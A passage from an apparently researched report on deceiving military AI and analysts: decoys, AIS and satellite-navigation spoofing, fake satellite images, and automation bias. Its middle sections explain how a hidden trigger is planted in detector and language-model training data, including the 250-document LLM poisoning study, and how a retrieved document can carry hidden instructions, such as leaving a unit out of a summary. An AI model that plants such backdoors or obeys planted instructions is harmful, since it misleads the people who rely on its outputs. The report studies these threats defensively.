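His own wartime experience is better evidence, though it involved deceiving people rather than AI. In January 2025 he was in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk, where staff did not know who held a nearby trench. He radioed for help, pretending to be inside it. Two minutes later, a Ukrainian drone's thermal camera showed two figures leaving a bunker with a third, unarmed person and searching the trench. Russian soldiers had intercepted the false call, and their reaction, which deceivers seldom get to see so directly, revealed that they held the position.

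Reports of decoys meant for AI-equipped drones are weaker evidence that decoys work. *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) describes mannequins in Russian trenches that an AI system could mistake for soldiers. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that Russia is also buying inflatable military equipment from China to lure Ukrainian drones. The purchases include inflatable fighter aircraft and tanks, according to *Ρωσία* (Katsaros, 2026). They suggest that Russian commanders expect the dummies to work, but do not establish that any have fooled a drone or its operator.

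In December 2026, Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* reported that Russian troops had left a dummy launcher in plain view near much better hidden real equipment. The report is a Ukrainian account with a video, and the drone operators evidently recognised the dummy. Such cases cannot show how often decoys succeed, because operators publicise the dummies they recognise and may record one that fooled them as a destroyed launcher.

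### Decoys in the war with Iran

Iran built false launch sites in remote deserts, according to Ynet's *Not just missiles and jets*. The Revolutionary Guards reportedly made launchers from fibreglass and wood and added conductive materials to imitate a real missile's radar echo. The sites were therefore meant to deceive radar satellites as well as cameras, and the analysts who read the images. Ynet, citing the American press, says Israeli and US jets struck such sites more than once, but it does not identify any of the sites.

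US intelligence assessments offer some support. *Iran Retains Significant Missile Capability Despite Weeks of US-Led Strikes* (The Algemeiner, April 2026) carried an i24 News summary of a New York Times report on them. The Pentagon had claimed strikes on more than 11,000 targets in five weeks, but analysts believed many of the locations contained dummy installations. This account is third-hand, though American officials had little reason to invent a problem that made their campaign look less successful. *Iran repairs bombed missile launchers, silos in just hours?* (The Week, April 2026), published the same day, reported that decoys had seriously affected US estimates of Iran's remaining strength. It probably drew on the same intelligence, so the two articles should count as one source.

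Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, asserts in *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026) that American strike footage shows attacks on empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys. Iran benefits if the United States appears to be wasting its weapons, so the claim is weaker evidence than the American assessments.

Decoys also distort the count of what a strike destroyed. After the Israel–Iran war of June 2025, Israel estimated that it had destroyed 50 to 60 percent of Iran's 200 to 250 launchers, or 100 to 150. The Insider reports visual confirmation for only 60, an alternative estimate of 20, and decoys among the confirmed targets. If a force believes it has destroyed 120 of 225 launchers, but 30 of the 120 were decoys, the enemy has 135 launchers left rather than the 105 in the force's records.

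A disputed case from March 2026 shows how hard it can be to verify a decoy from published footage. On 4 March the Israeli military posted infrared video of a strike on what it called an Mi-17 helicopter. Social media users argued that the helicopter was a painting on the ground, because its rotor blades looked the same after the explosion. NDTV's *Did Israel Bomb A Helicopter Painting?* reports that other users attached a note to one such post, arguing that a painting could hardly produce the cool shadows in the video. Ground shaded by a raised object does stay cooler, so this is a good argument against a painting, but a full-size dummy would cast a shadow too. Manojlović (2026), in *Image of Painted Iranian Aircraft Strike Was Created Using AI*, notes that no official has confirmed that the helicopter was a decoy. The image in her title is a separate, fabricated one that shows bombed paintings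 of jets.

The United States and Israel also used deception. An unnamed Israeli defence official told NPR, in *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026), that American warplanes parked in southern Israel before the war to distract Iran. Israel was meanwhile preparing its own jets at a base in the north. NPR adds that Iran may have been watching through Chinese satellite images. Because the aircraft were real, a detector could have identified and counted them correctly while its users still misjudged where the attack would start. Ynet reports that Israeli and American bases also displayed inflatable aircraft. Neither report shows that Iran saw the aircraft or changed its plans because of them.

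*ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) describes wreckage as the clearest sign yet that US forces are using another American decoy, the ADM-160, around Iran. This small, air-launched craft imitates an aircraft on radar. The wreckage does not show whether an Iranian crew mistook the decoy for an aircraft. But a crew can give away its position just by switching on its radar to examine such a decoy.

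It is unclear from these cases how often decoys deceive AI in particular. Neither Ynet nor the Algemeiner specifies whether software or an analyst first labelled Iran's dummies as launchers. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested how well models distinguish decoys from real equipment. Such a test would put real vehicles and copies on the same ground and record how many of each the model labelled as real vehicles. Stein and colleagues measured only the effect of camouflage on real vehicles.

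### False positions at sea

Large ships broadcast their identity, position, course and speed over the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists mainly to prevent collisions. The system does not verify these messages. In June 2021, the tracking site MarineTraffic showed the British destroyer HMS Defender and a Dutch frigate approaching Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Euronews (2021) reported that a live webcam showed both ships in port at Odesa, about 300 kilometres away. The false AIS messages misled the tracking site and potentially anyone who relied on it.

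The incident was part of a wider pattern. Analysts had already noticed ships that appeared to cross Antarctica or circle in the Utah desert, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*. They searched for tracks with the same technical pattern as known fakes and used other sources to check where the ships really were. Global Fishing Watch confirmed false positions for 15 naval vessels from seven countries and suspected them for nearly a hundred.

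The researchers did not know who had faked the warships' positions. Defence sources suspected Russia of faking HMS Defender's position, although two of the ships with suspected false tracks were Russian. In the BBC's *Warship positions faked including UK aircraft carrier*, Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, said the military effect was limited because warships would never use AIS during tension or war. A false track could still matter politically if people believed that a NATO warship had approached a Russian naval base.

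A ship can also broadcast a false identity over AIS. The Russian warship Boikiy did so while passing through the English Channel, as the BBC established from satellite images and webcam footage in *Russian naval ship 'disguised' itself while passing through English Channel*. Someone watching only AIS would have missed the warship, but a British defence ministry source said the Royal Navy shadowed it.

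In the war with Iran, false satellite-navigation signals affected far more ships. Jamming drowns out the real signals, while spoofing replaces them with false ones, so a receiver calculates the wrong position. Windward, a maritime data company, counted more than 1,650 vessels with interference on 7 March 2026 (*GPS Jamming Rises 55% in a Week in the Middle East Gulf*). Some ships appeared to circle inland airports. Three days later, others appeared to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz, according to MarineTraffic data in Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026).

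An experienced crew soon notices when its screen shows the ship on land. But in Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher at the University of Texas, explains that the same false position goes out over AIS to other ships and coastal receivers. People watching from elsewhere are therefore the most easily misled. Deceiving ships may not have been the purpose. An expert told Lloyd's List that Iran was probably trying to deny use of the strait, while neighbouring countries had switched on defences against drones.

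### When a second sensor helps

Combining sensors can expose both decoys and false positions. Suppose an area holds 100 real launchers and 100 decoys. A camera with a detector reports 90 of the launchers and 80 of the decoys. Staff then check each report with a second sensor, such as radar, and keep only the reports it confirms.

| Evidence | Launchers reported | Decoys reported | Chance that a report is a real launcher |
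|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 90 | 80 | 53% |
| Camera and a sensor that reports 90% of launchers and 10% of decoys | 81 | 8 | 91% |
| Camera and a sensor that reports 90% of launchers and 80% of decoys | 81 | 64 | 56% |

The camera report barely improves on the 50 percent chance of picking a real launcher at random. If a second sensor that rejects most decoys also reports a launcher, the chance rises to 91 percent. If decoys fool the second sensor as easily as they fool the camera, the chance rises only to 56 percent, even though both sensors agree.

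Requiring agreement also loses nine real launchers that the camera had found. They make up 11 percent of the 81 objects in the second row of the table, which only the camera reported as launchers. An object that only the camera reports is therefore probably a decoy.

The result depends heavily on how many decoys the enemy puts out. If decoys outnumber launchers four to one, a camera report has only a 22 percent chance of being right, and adding the good second sensor raises that to 72 percent. Cheap inflatables can therefore do harm through their number as well as their quality.

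These calculations assume that the sensors' errors are independent. If the camera reports a decoy, the second sensor is no more likely to report that decoy than any other. This may be false in practice, because a careful crew may build a copy with the right shape, heat and radar echo, while a careless crew gets all three wrong. The sensors would then tend to report the same decoys.

Shared errors matter most when every sensor is mediocre. Suppose three sensors each report 90 percent of launchers and 50 percent of decoys as launchers, and launchers and decoys are equally common. If the sensors' errors are independent, an object that all three report has an 85 percent chance of being real. If they always err on the same objects, the chance is 64 percent, the same as with one sensor. The good second sensor in the table is less vulnerable to shared errors because it reports only ten of the 100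 decoys. Even in the worst case, an object that both it and the camera report has about an 89 percent chance of being real.

However, that rate has to hold for the decoys the enemy is using now. A radar that rejects a bare fibreglass decoy may be fooled by one with reflectors, such as those Ynet describes. Heaters can likewise fool infrared cameras. Once the enemy knows which sensor exposes its decoys, it can improve them until the situation in the second row of the table becomes the one in the third.

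Spoofed satellite navigation in the Gulf can introduce the same error into several sources. A ship's chart display, its AIS broadcast, a neighbouring ship's screen and a coastal receiver can all show the same false position for the ship because all four depend on the same spoofed receiver. Software that counts them as four separate sources would assign more confidence to that false position. Radar that does not use satellite navigation, or a lookout with binoculars, provides an independent check.

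Other sources can also find ships that AIS does not show. On 21 April 2026 Windward identified 296 vessels off the Iranian port of Bandar Abbas, and only 74 were transmitting AIS signals, according to Fortune's *The Strait of Hormuz is a data problem* (2026). A tracker that relied on AIS alone would have missed the other 222, or three quarters of the total. The figures come from a company that sells tracking based on multiple sources, but the webcams that exposed the false warship positions also show, on a small scale, the benefit of supplementing AIS.

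### Watching over time

Watching what an object does over time is another way to expose decoys. A real launcher needs a crew, fuel and missiles, and it eventually moves or fires. An inflatable copy doesn't leave wheel tracks, and its shape may sag or shift in the wind. Repeated pictures from the same camera are useful mainly for showing these changes. If the object doesn't move, the extra pictures aren't independent checks, because a copy that looked right the first time will probably look right again.

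Suppose a real launcher moves on 30 percent of days and a decoy never moves. If an object is at first equally likely to be either, and analysts watch it for seven days without seeing it move, the chance that it is real falls to about 8 percent. This calculation assumes that each day is independent of the last, but a launcher awaiting repair may stay still for weeks. It also assumes that decoys stay in place, but soldiers can drag one to a new place every few nights.

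In March 2026, US Central Command released video of American forces following the movements of Iranian mobile missile launchers disguised as trucks and destroying them, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Destroys Iranian Missile Launchers Disguised as Trucks* (2026). This is an American claim, and the command would have no footage of disguised launchers that its forces never noticed. Still, a launcher is harder to disguise once it has fired a missile.

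Maurin expects a new decoy to work best when an opponent first encounters it, because a system trained on confirmed examples will learn to label it as fake. Before developers can train the system this way, someone has to recognise the decoy and record how it differs from the real object.

Movement does little to distinguish Gerbera and Parodiya decoys from armed drones, because the decoys fly towards Ukraine alongside them. A radar crew may have only minutes to decide whether to fire. On the ground, watching one suspected launcher for a week takes a drone away from other searches, and a real launcher may fire before the week is over.

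## Can false data be planted in the models or their sources?

An adversary can also deceive these systems by tampering with the examples that train a model, the images that analysts study or the documents that a language model summarises. This requires no change to the scene being observed. Laboratory experiments show that planted training data can change how a model behaves, but no confirmed case in a military system appears to be public. Fabricated satellite images circulated widely during the 2026 war with Iran, though mostly among the public.

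### Data poisoning and hidden triggers

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model errs in a way the attacker wants. If the poisoned model becomes worse at everything, its developers will probably notice when they test it. A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a vehicle detector by pasting a small pattern onto some training images of tanks and changing their labels to "truck". The model learns to associate the pattern with trucks. A crew then prints the pattern and fixes it to a real tank so that the detector will label it a truck. The developers' test images do not contain the pattern, so precision and recall can look normal.

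An attacker who poisons the training data can use almost any pattern as a trigger, because the training creates the weakness, whereas an adversarial patch has to be computed to exploit a weakness the model already has. But the attacker has to reach the data long before the battle, and the developers then have to train the model on it.

Some attackers need access only to the labels. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes an attack for cases where a developer outsources labelling and checks the images for tampering. The attacker changes no pixels, so the trigger must be something already in the images. For example, a corrupt labeller might mark tanks as trucks only when they are beside a fuel tanker.

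Buying labels gives more people a chance to poison a model. NGA's main labelling contractor specialises in classified work and presumably vets its staff, but anyone can post pictures that end up in a public collection. The publisher of a shared pretrained model controlled all of its training, and users often cannot inspect the training data. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) notes that military developers are adopting public data and pretrained models because working without them is very slow and sometimes impossible.

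### How much poison an attack needs

Liezenga's team at the Dutch institute TNO tested a backdoor on a military vehicle detector. They gathered 1,456 public photographs of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They pasted a patch into the corner of some training images and relabelled the objects in them as military trucks. After training, they added the patch to every test image and counted how often the detector misclassified objects as military trucks.

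The table gives the range of results over nine patch sizes. The team measured the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on images without the patch.

| Detector | Training images poisoned | Attack success | F1 score without the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | None | – | 94% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17–29% | 77–86% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35–52% | 62–75% |
| YOLOv10 | None | – | 95% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5–10% | 88–92% |
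| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17–39% | 80–86% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37–50% | 65–77% |

The attack often worked when 40 percent of the images were poisoned, but the detector became so much worse in ordinary use that its developers would probably have investigated. The attack rarely worked when 20 percent were poisoned, though the detector stayed close to normal. Even the higher success rates may overstate the patch's effect, because the poisoned detectors often misclassified objects in clean images as trucks at a similar or higher rate. The wrong labels alone may have caused much of the misclassification.

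*BadDet+* (2026) also finds that earlier backdoor attacks on detectors fail in some cases even when a much larger share of the data is poisoned, and concludes that poisoning the data is not enough. If so, the publisher of a pretrained model may be a greater danger than a dishonest labeller, because the publisher also controls the training.

An attacker can poison a language model by corrupting a far smaller share of its data. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish.

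With 250 planted documents, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for them the 250 documents were only 0.00016 percent of the training data. One person could write 250 web pages, but even 0.1 percent of the largest models' training data would be hundreds of millions of words.

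The team found that the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to its job. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an adversary might infiltrate them, although researchers know less about how practical this would be.

Gibberish is easy to notice, and the researchers chose it because they could measure it during training. An adversary would gain more from a model that left one army unit out of its summaries, but the team did not test this. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Models of 13 billion parameters are also small by current standards.

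The gap between 40 percent and 0.00016 percent partly reflects the size of the training sets. Thirty percent of TNO's photographs is at most 437 images, which is not far from 250 documents. If for detectors, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, those images might be enough to poison a set of 10,000, or about 4 percent of it. Neither study tested this, and the failures in *BadDet+* are a reason to doubt it.

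### Searching a training set for poison

Liezenga and colleagues also built a scanner, AutoDetect, that looks for patches before training begins. It uses a neural network that compresses and rebuilds images. Because the network has learned from ordinary images, it rebuilds an unusual patch badly. The software divides each image into small squares and flags the image if its worst square has an unusually large error.

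On the military photographs, AutoDetect scored 0.941 on a standard measure of how well it separates poisoned images from clean ones. This means that a randomly chosen poisoned image would have a larger error than a randomly chosen clean one about 94 percent of the time. An existing method scored 0.902 on the same photographs but only 0.633 on a large collection of everyday pictures, where AutoDetect scored 0.965.

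Half of the images in these tests were poisoned. In practice the share would probably be much lower, and most alarms would then be false, as in a search for rare vehicles. If 100 of 10,000 images were poisoned, a scanner that flagged 90 of them and a tenth of the clean ones would raise 1,080 alarms, 990 of them false. Checking the flagged images by eye would still be much quicker than checking all 10,000. However, such a scanner cannot find an attack that changes only the labels.

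### Fabricated satellite images

A forger can generate a whole satellite image or alter part of a real one. An altered image is often more convincing because the roads, coastline and buildings are already correct. In March 2026 DW's *Fact check* (2026) examined three fakes from the war with Iran, all of them on the social network X.

The Tehran Times, a newspaper linked to the Iranian state, posted pictures that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar before and after a drone strike. The post drew more than 950,000 views. The "before" picture was a genuine Google Earth image from February 2025, but it showed a US naval base in Bahrain. The "after" picture was AI-generated, and some buildings had changed shape between the two. Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine satellite images showed damage there.

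Another picture, of burning oil fields in Qatar, still carried the watermark of Google's Gemini model in one corner. The third showed smoke over Qatar's Ras Laffan refinery. The forger had used a real image of the oil tanks, so comparing the layout with a map would not have exposed the fake. But the plumes of smoke were nearly identical, which suggested that someone had copied them.

Forgery became even easier on 30 July 2026, when Google added a feature to Google Earth that let users alter the view by typing a description. A researcher used it to put a fake Russian missile silo beside a real one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). Google temporarily withdrew the feature the next day.

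The Federation of American Scientists expects such pictures to cause public panic and confusion but doubts that they would start wars, influence targeting or fool another country's military intelligence. This is plausible, because major powers have their own satellites and receive the images directly. Forces without their own satellites depend more on commercial and public imagery.

A fake can also affect operations before anyone has time to check it. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025, when an AI-generated picture appeared to show severe damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster after a minor earthquake in England. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late. An army that halted a convoy to check such a picture would lose time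 even if it never believed the picture was real.

False pictures can also come through a trusted supplier. *Fact check* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) reports that AI-generated photographs from Iran reached several international news organisations, including its publisher, DW, through the agency SalamPix. The Decoder reports that an Iranian photographer admitted passing on images from a Revolutionary Guards platform without labelling their origin.

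### How well people and software spot fakes

Kamali's team asked 32 US government intelligence analysts to judge whether 40 images of people were real or AI-generated, with no time limit. About half were AI-generated. The analysts were right 72 percent of the time. They recognised 78 percent of the AI-generated images but mistook 33 percent of the real photographs for fakes.

The analysts then had a 30-minute lesson on common flaws in AI-generated pictures and judged 40 more pictures. The lesson raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points, mainly because they wrongly rejected fewer real photographs. The gain was concentrated in portraits, where flaws such as waxy skin are easy to see. Satellite images show no skin or hands, so the scores and the benefit of the lesson may not apply to overhead imagery.

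Software can detect fake overhead images very accurately when the fakes resemble those in its training data. *Deepfake Geography* (Yerzhanuly, 2025) reports 95 percent accuracy for a model trained and tested on images from the same two collections, whose fakes came from older generators. Such a score may mean little for other images. In *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026), a team at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States trained other detectors on each of those two collections and tested them on a new, more varied one. Accuracy was between 45 and 77 percent, where guessing would give 50.

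The team also trained five detectors on its own collection and made the test harder in two steps.

| Detector | Familiar generators and image sources | New generators | New generators and image sources | Genuine images accepted in the hardest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 99% | 89% | 81% | 82% |
| DINOv3-sup | 99% | 85% | 82% | 93% |
| Co-Spy | 95% | 86% | 69% | 54% |
| SimLBR | 94% | 85% | 79% | 79% |
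| UnivFD | 65% | 63% | 70% | 68% |

The four better detectors missed more fakes when the fakes came from new generators. When the genuine images also came from unfamiliar sources, these detectors caught the same share of fakes as before but rejected more genuine images. Co-Spy rejected nearly half of them. An agency that started buying images from a new satellite company could find its detector rejecting more genuine images without any enemy action.

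Even DINOv3-sup, which made the fewest such mistakes, would raise many false alarms when fakes are rare. It caught 72 percent of the fakes in the hardest test. If ten of 10,000 images were fake, it would flag about seven of the fakes and 699 genuine images, so only 1 percent of its alarms would be correct.

Finding the altered part of an image is also difficult. One program located alterations almost perfectly in an older collection, with an F1 score of 0.95, but scored 0.27 on the Oak Ridge images. Training on those images raised the score to 0.80. Objects copied from elsewhere in the same picture remained among the hardest to find, probably because the copied pixels come from the same camera and match their surroundings.

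### Genuine evidence dismissed as fake

Convincing fakes make it easier to deny real evidence. *AI on the frontlines*, from the EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, reports that people were already flagging real images as false five days into the war with Iran. One widely shared post claimed that video of the bombed school in Minab came from Peshawar, in Pakistan. DW found that the video was genuine.

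President Trump suggested in a Fox News interview on 14 July 2026 that satellite pictures of American missile debris in Minab could be "AI generated" but offered no evidence, according to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. He also acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to the strike. Senate Democrats' *Trey Yingst Interviews President Trump at the White House* (2026) provides a transcript of the interview.

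Other evidence points strongly to American responsibility. Cohen reports that the first stages of the US military's damage assessment indicated it within a week. The investigative group Bellingcat separately examined a video of the strike. According to PolitiFact, its researchers matched trees, walls and power poles to satellite imagery, compared the shadows with the time of the attack and found no sign of AI alteration. This check does not authenticate the images Trump questioned.

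A forgery can also discredit a true report. Someone who learns that the Tehran Times picture was fake may conclude that the base in Bahrain was undamaged. WNYC, carrying an NPR report on the Google Earth feature, warns that governments will now be more likely to call real satellite images fake. Headquarters staff who become too suspicious could discard a correct warning.

### False text in open sources

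A system that summarises documents usually begins by searching for those that match the user's question. It adds their text to the language model's input, and the model writes an answer from that text. A false statement in one of those documents can reach the summary even if nobody has tampered with the model. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) includes this route in its classification of attacks, alongside poisoned training data.

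Planting a false document in the sources a model searches requires less access than planting a backdoor in the model. The attacker only has to publish something that the search will find, and it can take effect the same day. Staff who discover the document can delete it, whereas a backdoor stays in the model until developers retrain it.

Suppose staff ask which bridges over a river are still standing, and the search returns ten documents, four of which repeat the same invented post about a collapsed bridge. A model that treats those four as independent sources will report the collapse with too much confidence. Circular reporting can mislead human analysts in the same way. A document can also contain hidden instructions, such as an order to leave out a certain unit. The model may follow them because it receives evidence and instructions as one stream of text.

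False material can be more persuasive when it is published under a real organisation's name. The fake picture of Ras Laffan came from an X account that used the name and stolen logos of MizarVision, a real Chinese satellite-intelligence company. DW notes that MizarVision publishes only on two Chinese platforms. A summariser that relied on the account's name would have attributed the forgery to the company. The case shows how false material can enter open sources, but there is no evidence that the picture reached a military system.

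### Records of origin and independent checks

One defence is to record where each image came from and who has handled it since. A satellite operator can also sign an image digitally. Software computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. If someone changes a single pixel, the check fails. Geoawesome suggests that this kind of record could help verify where imagery came from and how it was later processed.

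A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since the holder of the key signed it. The scene may still contain a decoy, such as an inflatable launcher, or the supplier may have altered the image before signing it. The Federation of American Scientists once bought an image of Volkel Air Base, in the Netherlands, that the Dutch seller had doctored. Screenshots lose the signature, and many genuine images are still unsigned, so a missing signature proves little.

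Analysts can also check an image's stated time and satellite against public orbital data, as ISS Tracker's *Do AI tools undermine trust in geospatial imagery?* describes. If the satellite was on the other side of the world at that time, the claim is false. A careful forger can pass this check by choosing a time when the satellite was overhead.

A separate picture of the same place is usually stronger evidence. When images appeared online of a burning terminal at Niamey airport in Niger, Vantor used its own satellite imagery to help confirm that they were fake, Dawn reports. This check depends on getting a second image soon enough. During the war with Iran, the satellite company Planet Labs extended its delay on releasing detailed images of the region from four days to two weeks, according to The Decoder. The delay mainly hampers journalists and others without their own satellites.

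Similar checks can protect training data. Developers can record who labelled each image, have a second person label a sample independently and keep a trusted test set that no contractor has handled. These steps would probably expose crude poisoning. A rare trigger could still go undetected if neither the sample nor the test set contained it.

### DARPA's SABER programme

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to test military AI against deliberate attacks. DARPA acknowledges in *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that researchers have mostly demonstrated such attacks in laboratories, with complete control over the data. The military lacks effective ways to assess the AI systems it has already deployed, according to Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend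 military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).

AFCEA reports that SABER's plan begins with four months of preparation, followed by a nine-month stage with four exercises. Red teams, which play the attacker, are to test uncrewed ground vehicles repeatedly and establish baseline measurements. Military Aerospace reported in February 2026 that the defence company BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop evaluation tools and take part in field tests.

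DARPA does not appear to have published results yet. The exercises that AFCEA describes centre on ground vehicles, and Kitware's work covers ground and air systems. Their results may therefore apply more to attacks on a vehicle's sensors than to poisoned labels or false documents in an intelligence database.

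## How do analysts judge what the machine reports?

When a detector makes a mistake, by accident or because an enemy has deceived it, the analyst who accepts or rejects its report is usually the last safeguard. Analysts may tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking (automation bias) or to reject its advice even when it is good (under-trust, which researchers often call algorithm aversion). Experiments have found both tendencies, but mostly among students and members of the public.

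### How the two errors arise

Automation bias can lead an analyst to act on a wrong report, such as one that identifies a rock as a launcher. Researchers call this an error of commission. An error of omission occurs when the machine raises no alert and nobody looks further. For example, an analyst who has come to rely on a detector's boxes may never search the part of an image where it missed a launcher under trees.

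Checking a detector's reports becomes less rewarding as the detector gets more accurate. An analyst who takes 30 seconds to check each report will find a mistake about once a minute if half the reports are wrong. If only 2 percent are wrong, the analyst will find one about every 25 minutes, and most of the checking will seem wasted. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review of experiments in which people made more errors from insufficient checking when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

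A better detector can be worth having even if analysts become complacent. If analysts catch 90 percent of 500 false reports, 50 get through. If a better detector raises only 20 false reports and analysts catch 30 percent of them, 14 get through.

Analysts are more likely to under-trust the machine when most of its reports are wrong. In the earlier example of a search over open country, only 12 of 1,012 reports were correct. An analyst who rejected all of them without looking would be right almost 99 percent of the time but would miss every vehicle.

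The analysts in Somalia who stopped using Maven's first models had good reason to distrust them. Katrina Manson told Hendrix that the Maven team then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work beside the analysts and adjust how they used the software. One choice was whether to mark a person with a box or with a solid blob, since a blob could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. The analysts began to find some of the detections useful, so their distrust was partly a response to a poor display.

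Distrust can also outlast the software that caused it. Target-recognition programs of the 1980s and 1990s were sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain. *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, says the programs' failures reinforced a conviction that only humans could analyse imagery.

Analysts can come to interpret a report differently out of habit, even if the software stays the same. Hart (2020), in *Vulnerabilities and Challenges of Integrating AI into Future Air Force Intelligence Systems*, gives the example of a sensor that flags anything unusual on the ground. If analysts report its detections and commanders repeatedly order strikes on them, everyone involved may start to treat the anomaly detector as a threat detector. Hart, an Air Force major, makes this argument without data on how often it happens.

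### Experiments with aided identification

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. Students with little experience of such aids expected them to be reliable. After seeing an aid make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable ones. People may be especially likely to lose trust in detectors this way, because detectors make mistakes that no person would, such as labelling clouds as school buses.

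*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a military setting, which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

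Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while more knowledge corrects this.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it may seem. Switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, and the advice was right about half the time. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to consider a second opinion. The upper end of the curve depends on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly.

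In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment with 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers rounds with AI advice in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to identify it themselves. The practice scores come from separate rounds without advice.

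| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as an estimated share of rounds with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. However, the number of rounds they analyzed casts doubt on the figures of 44 and 45 percent. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted a participant's first answer. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and about four in nine rounds came with AI advice, so about 524 of the easier rounds should have included it. The AI would have contradicted the cadet's first answer in roughly half of those, or 262, but the analysis covers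 516.

The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI and the cadet agreed. A cadet who was right, received correct advice and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected the advice. If so, the rejection figures are much too high, and the experiment doesn't show that under-trust is the more common error.

The figures for wrong advice are more reliable, because a participant could follow it only by switching answers. They may understate the problem, since wrong advice could mislead only people whose first answer was right. If participants were as accurate in the real rounds as in practice, wrong advice led the public to change about 35 percent of their correct answers and the cadets to change about 11 percent of theirs. This estimate is rough because the real rounds had time limits and partly hidden aircraft.

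Military training may not explain the cadets' advantage. They were much better at telling the aircraft apart, and a person who cannot do that loses little by taking advice. The cadets still did better after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI, but five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. The cadets were also not randomly assigned to West Point, so they may have been more careful before they arrived.

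### How far these results apply to analysts

Horowitz and Kahn tested members of the public, arguing that there was no reason to expect military personnel to perform this task differently. The later experiment undermines that argument, because cadets answered far more practice questions correctly than members of the public of about the same age and followed wrong advice less than half as often.

Cadets are not imagery analysts either. They spent a median of 12 minutes on the survey and judged ten aircraft each. An analyst knows the equipment better and can consult other intelligence, but may have to review hundreds of reports in a shift. Automation bias could therefore be more or less common among analysts than among cadets. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because it gave the cadets no chance to find something the AI had not reported.

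No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested trained imagery analysts as they reviewed a detector's reports. Kamali and colleagues tested working intelligence analysts, but only on whether they could tell real pictures from AI-generated ones without a detector's help.

Expertise may only partly protect against an AI's mistakes. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes healthcare tests in which AI advice made people perform either slightly better or much worse. Experts often struggled to recognise the AI's mistakes and recover from them.

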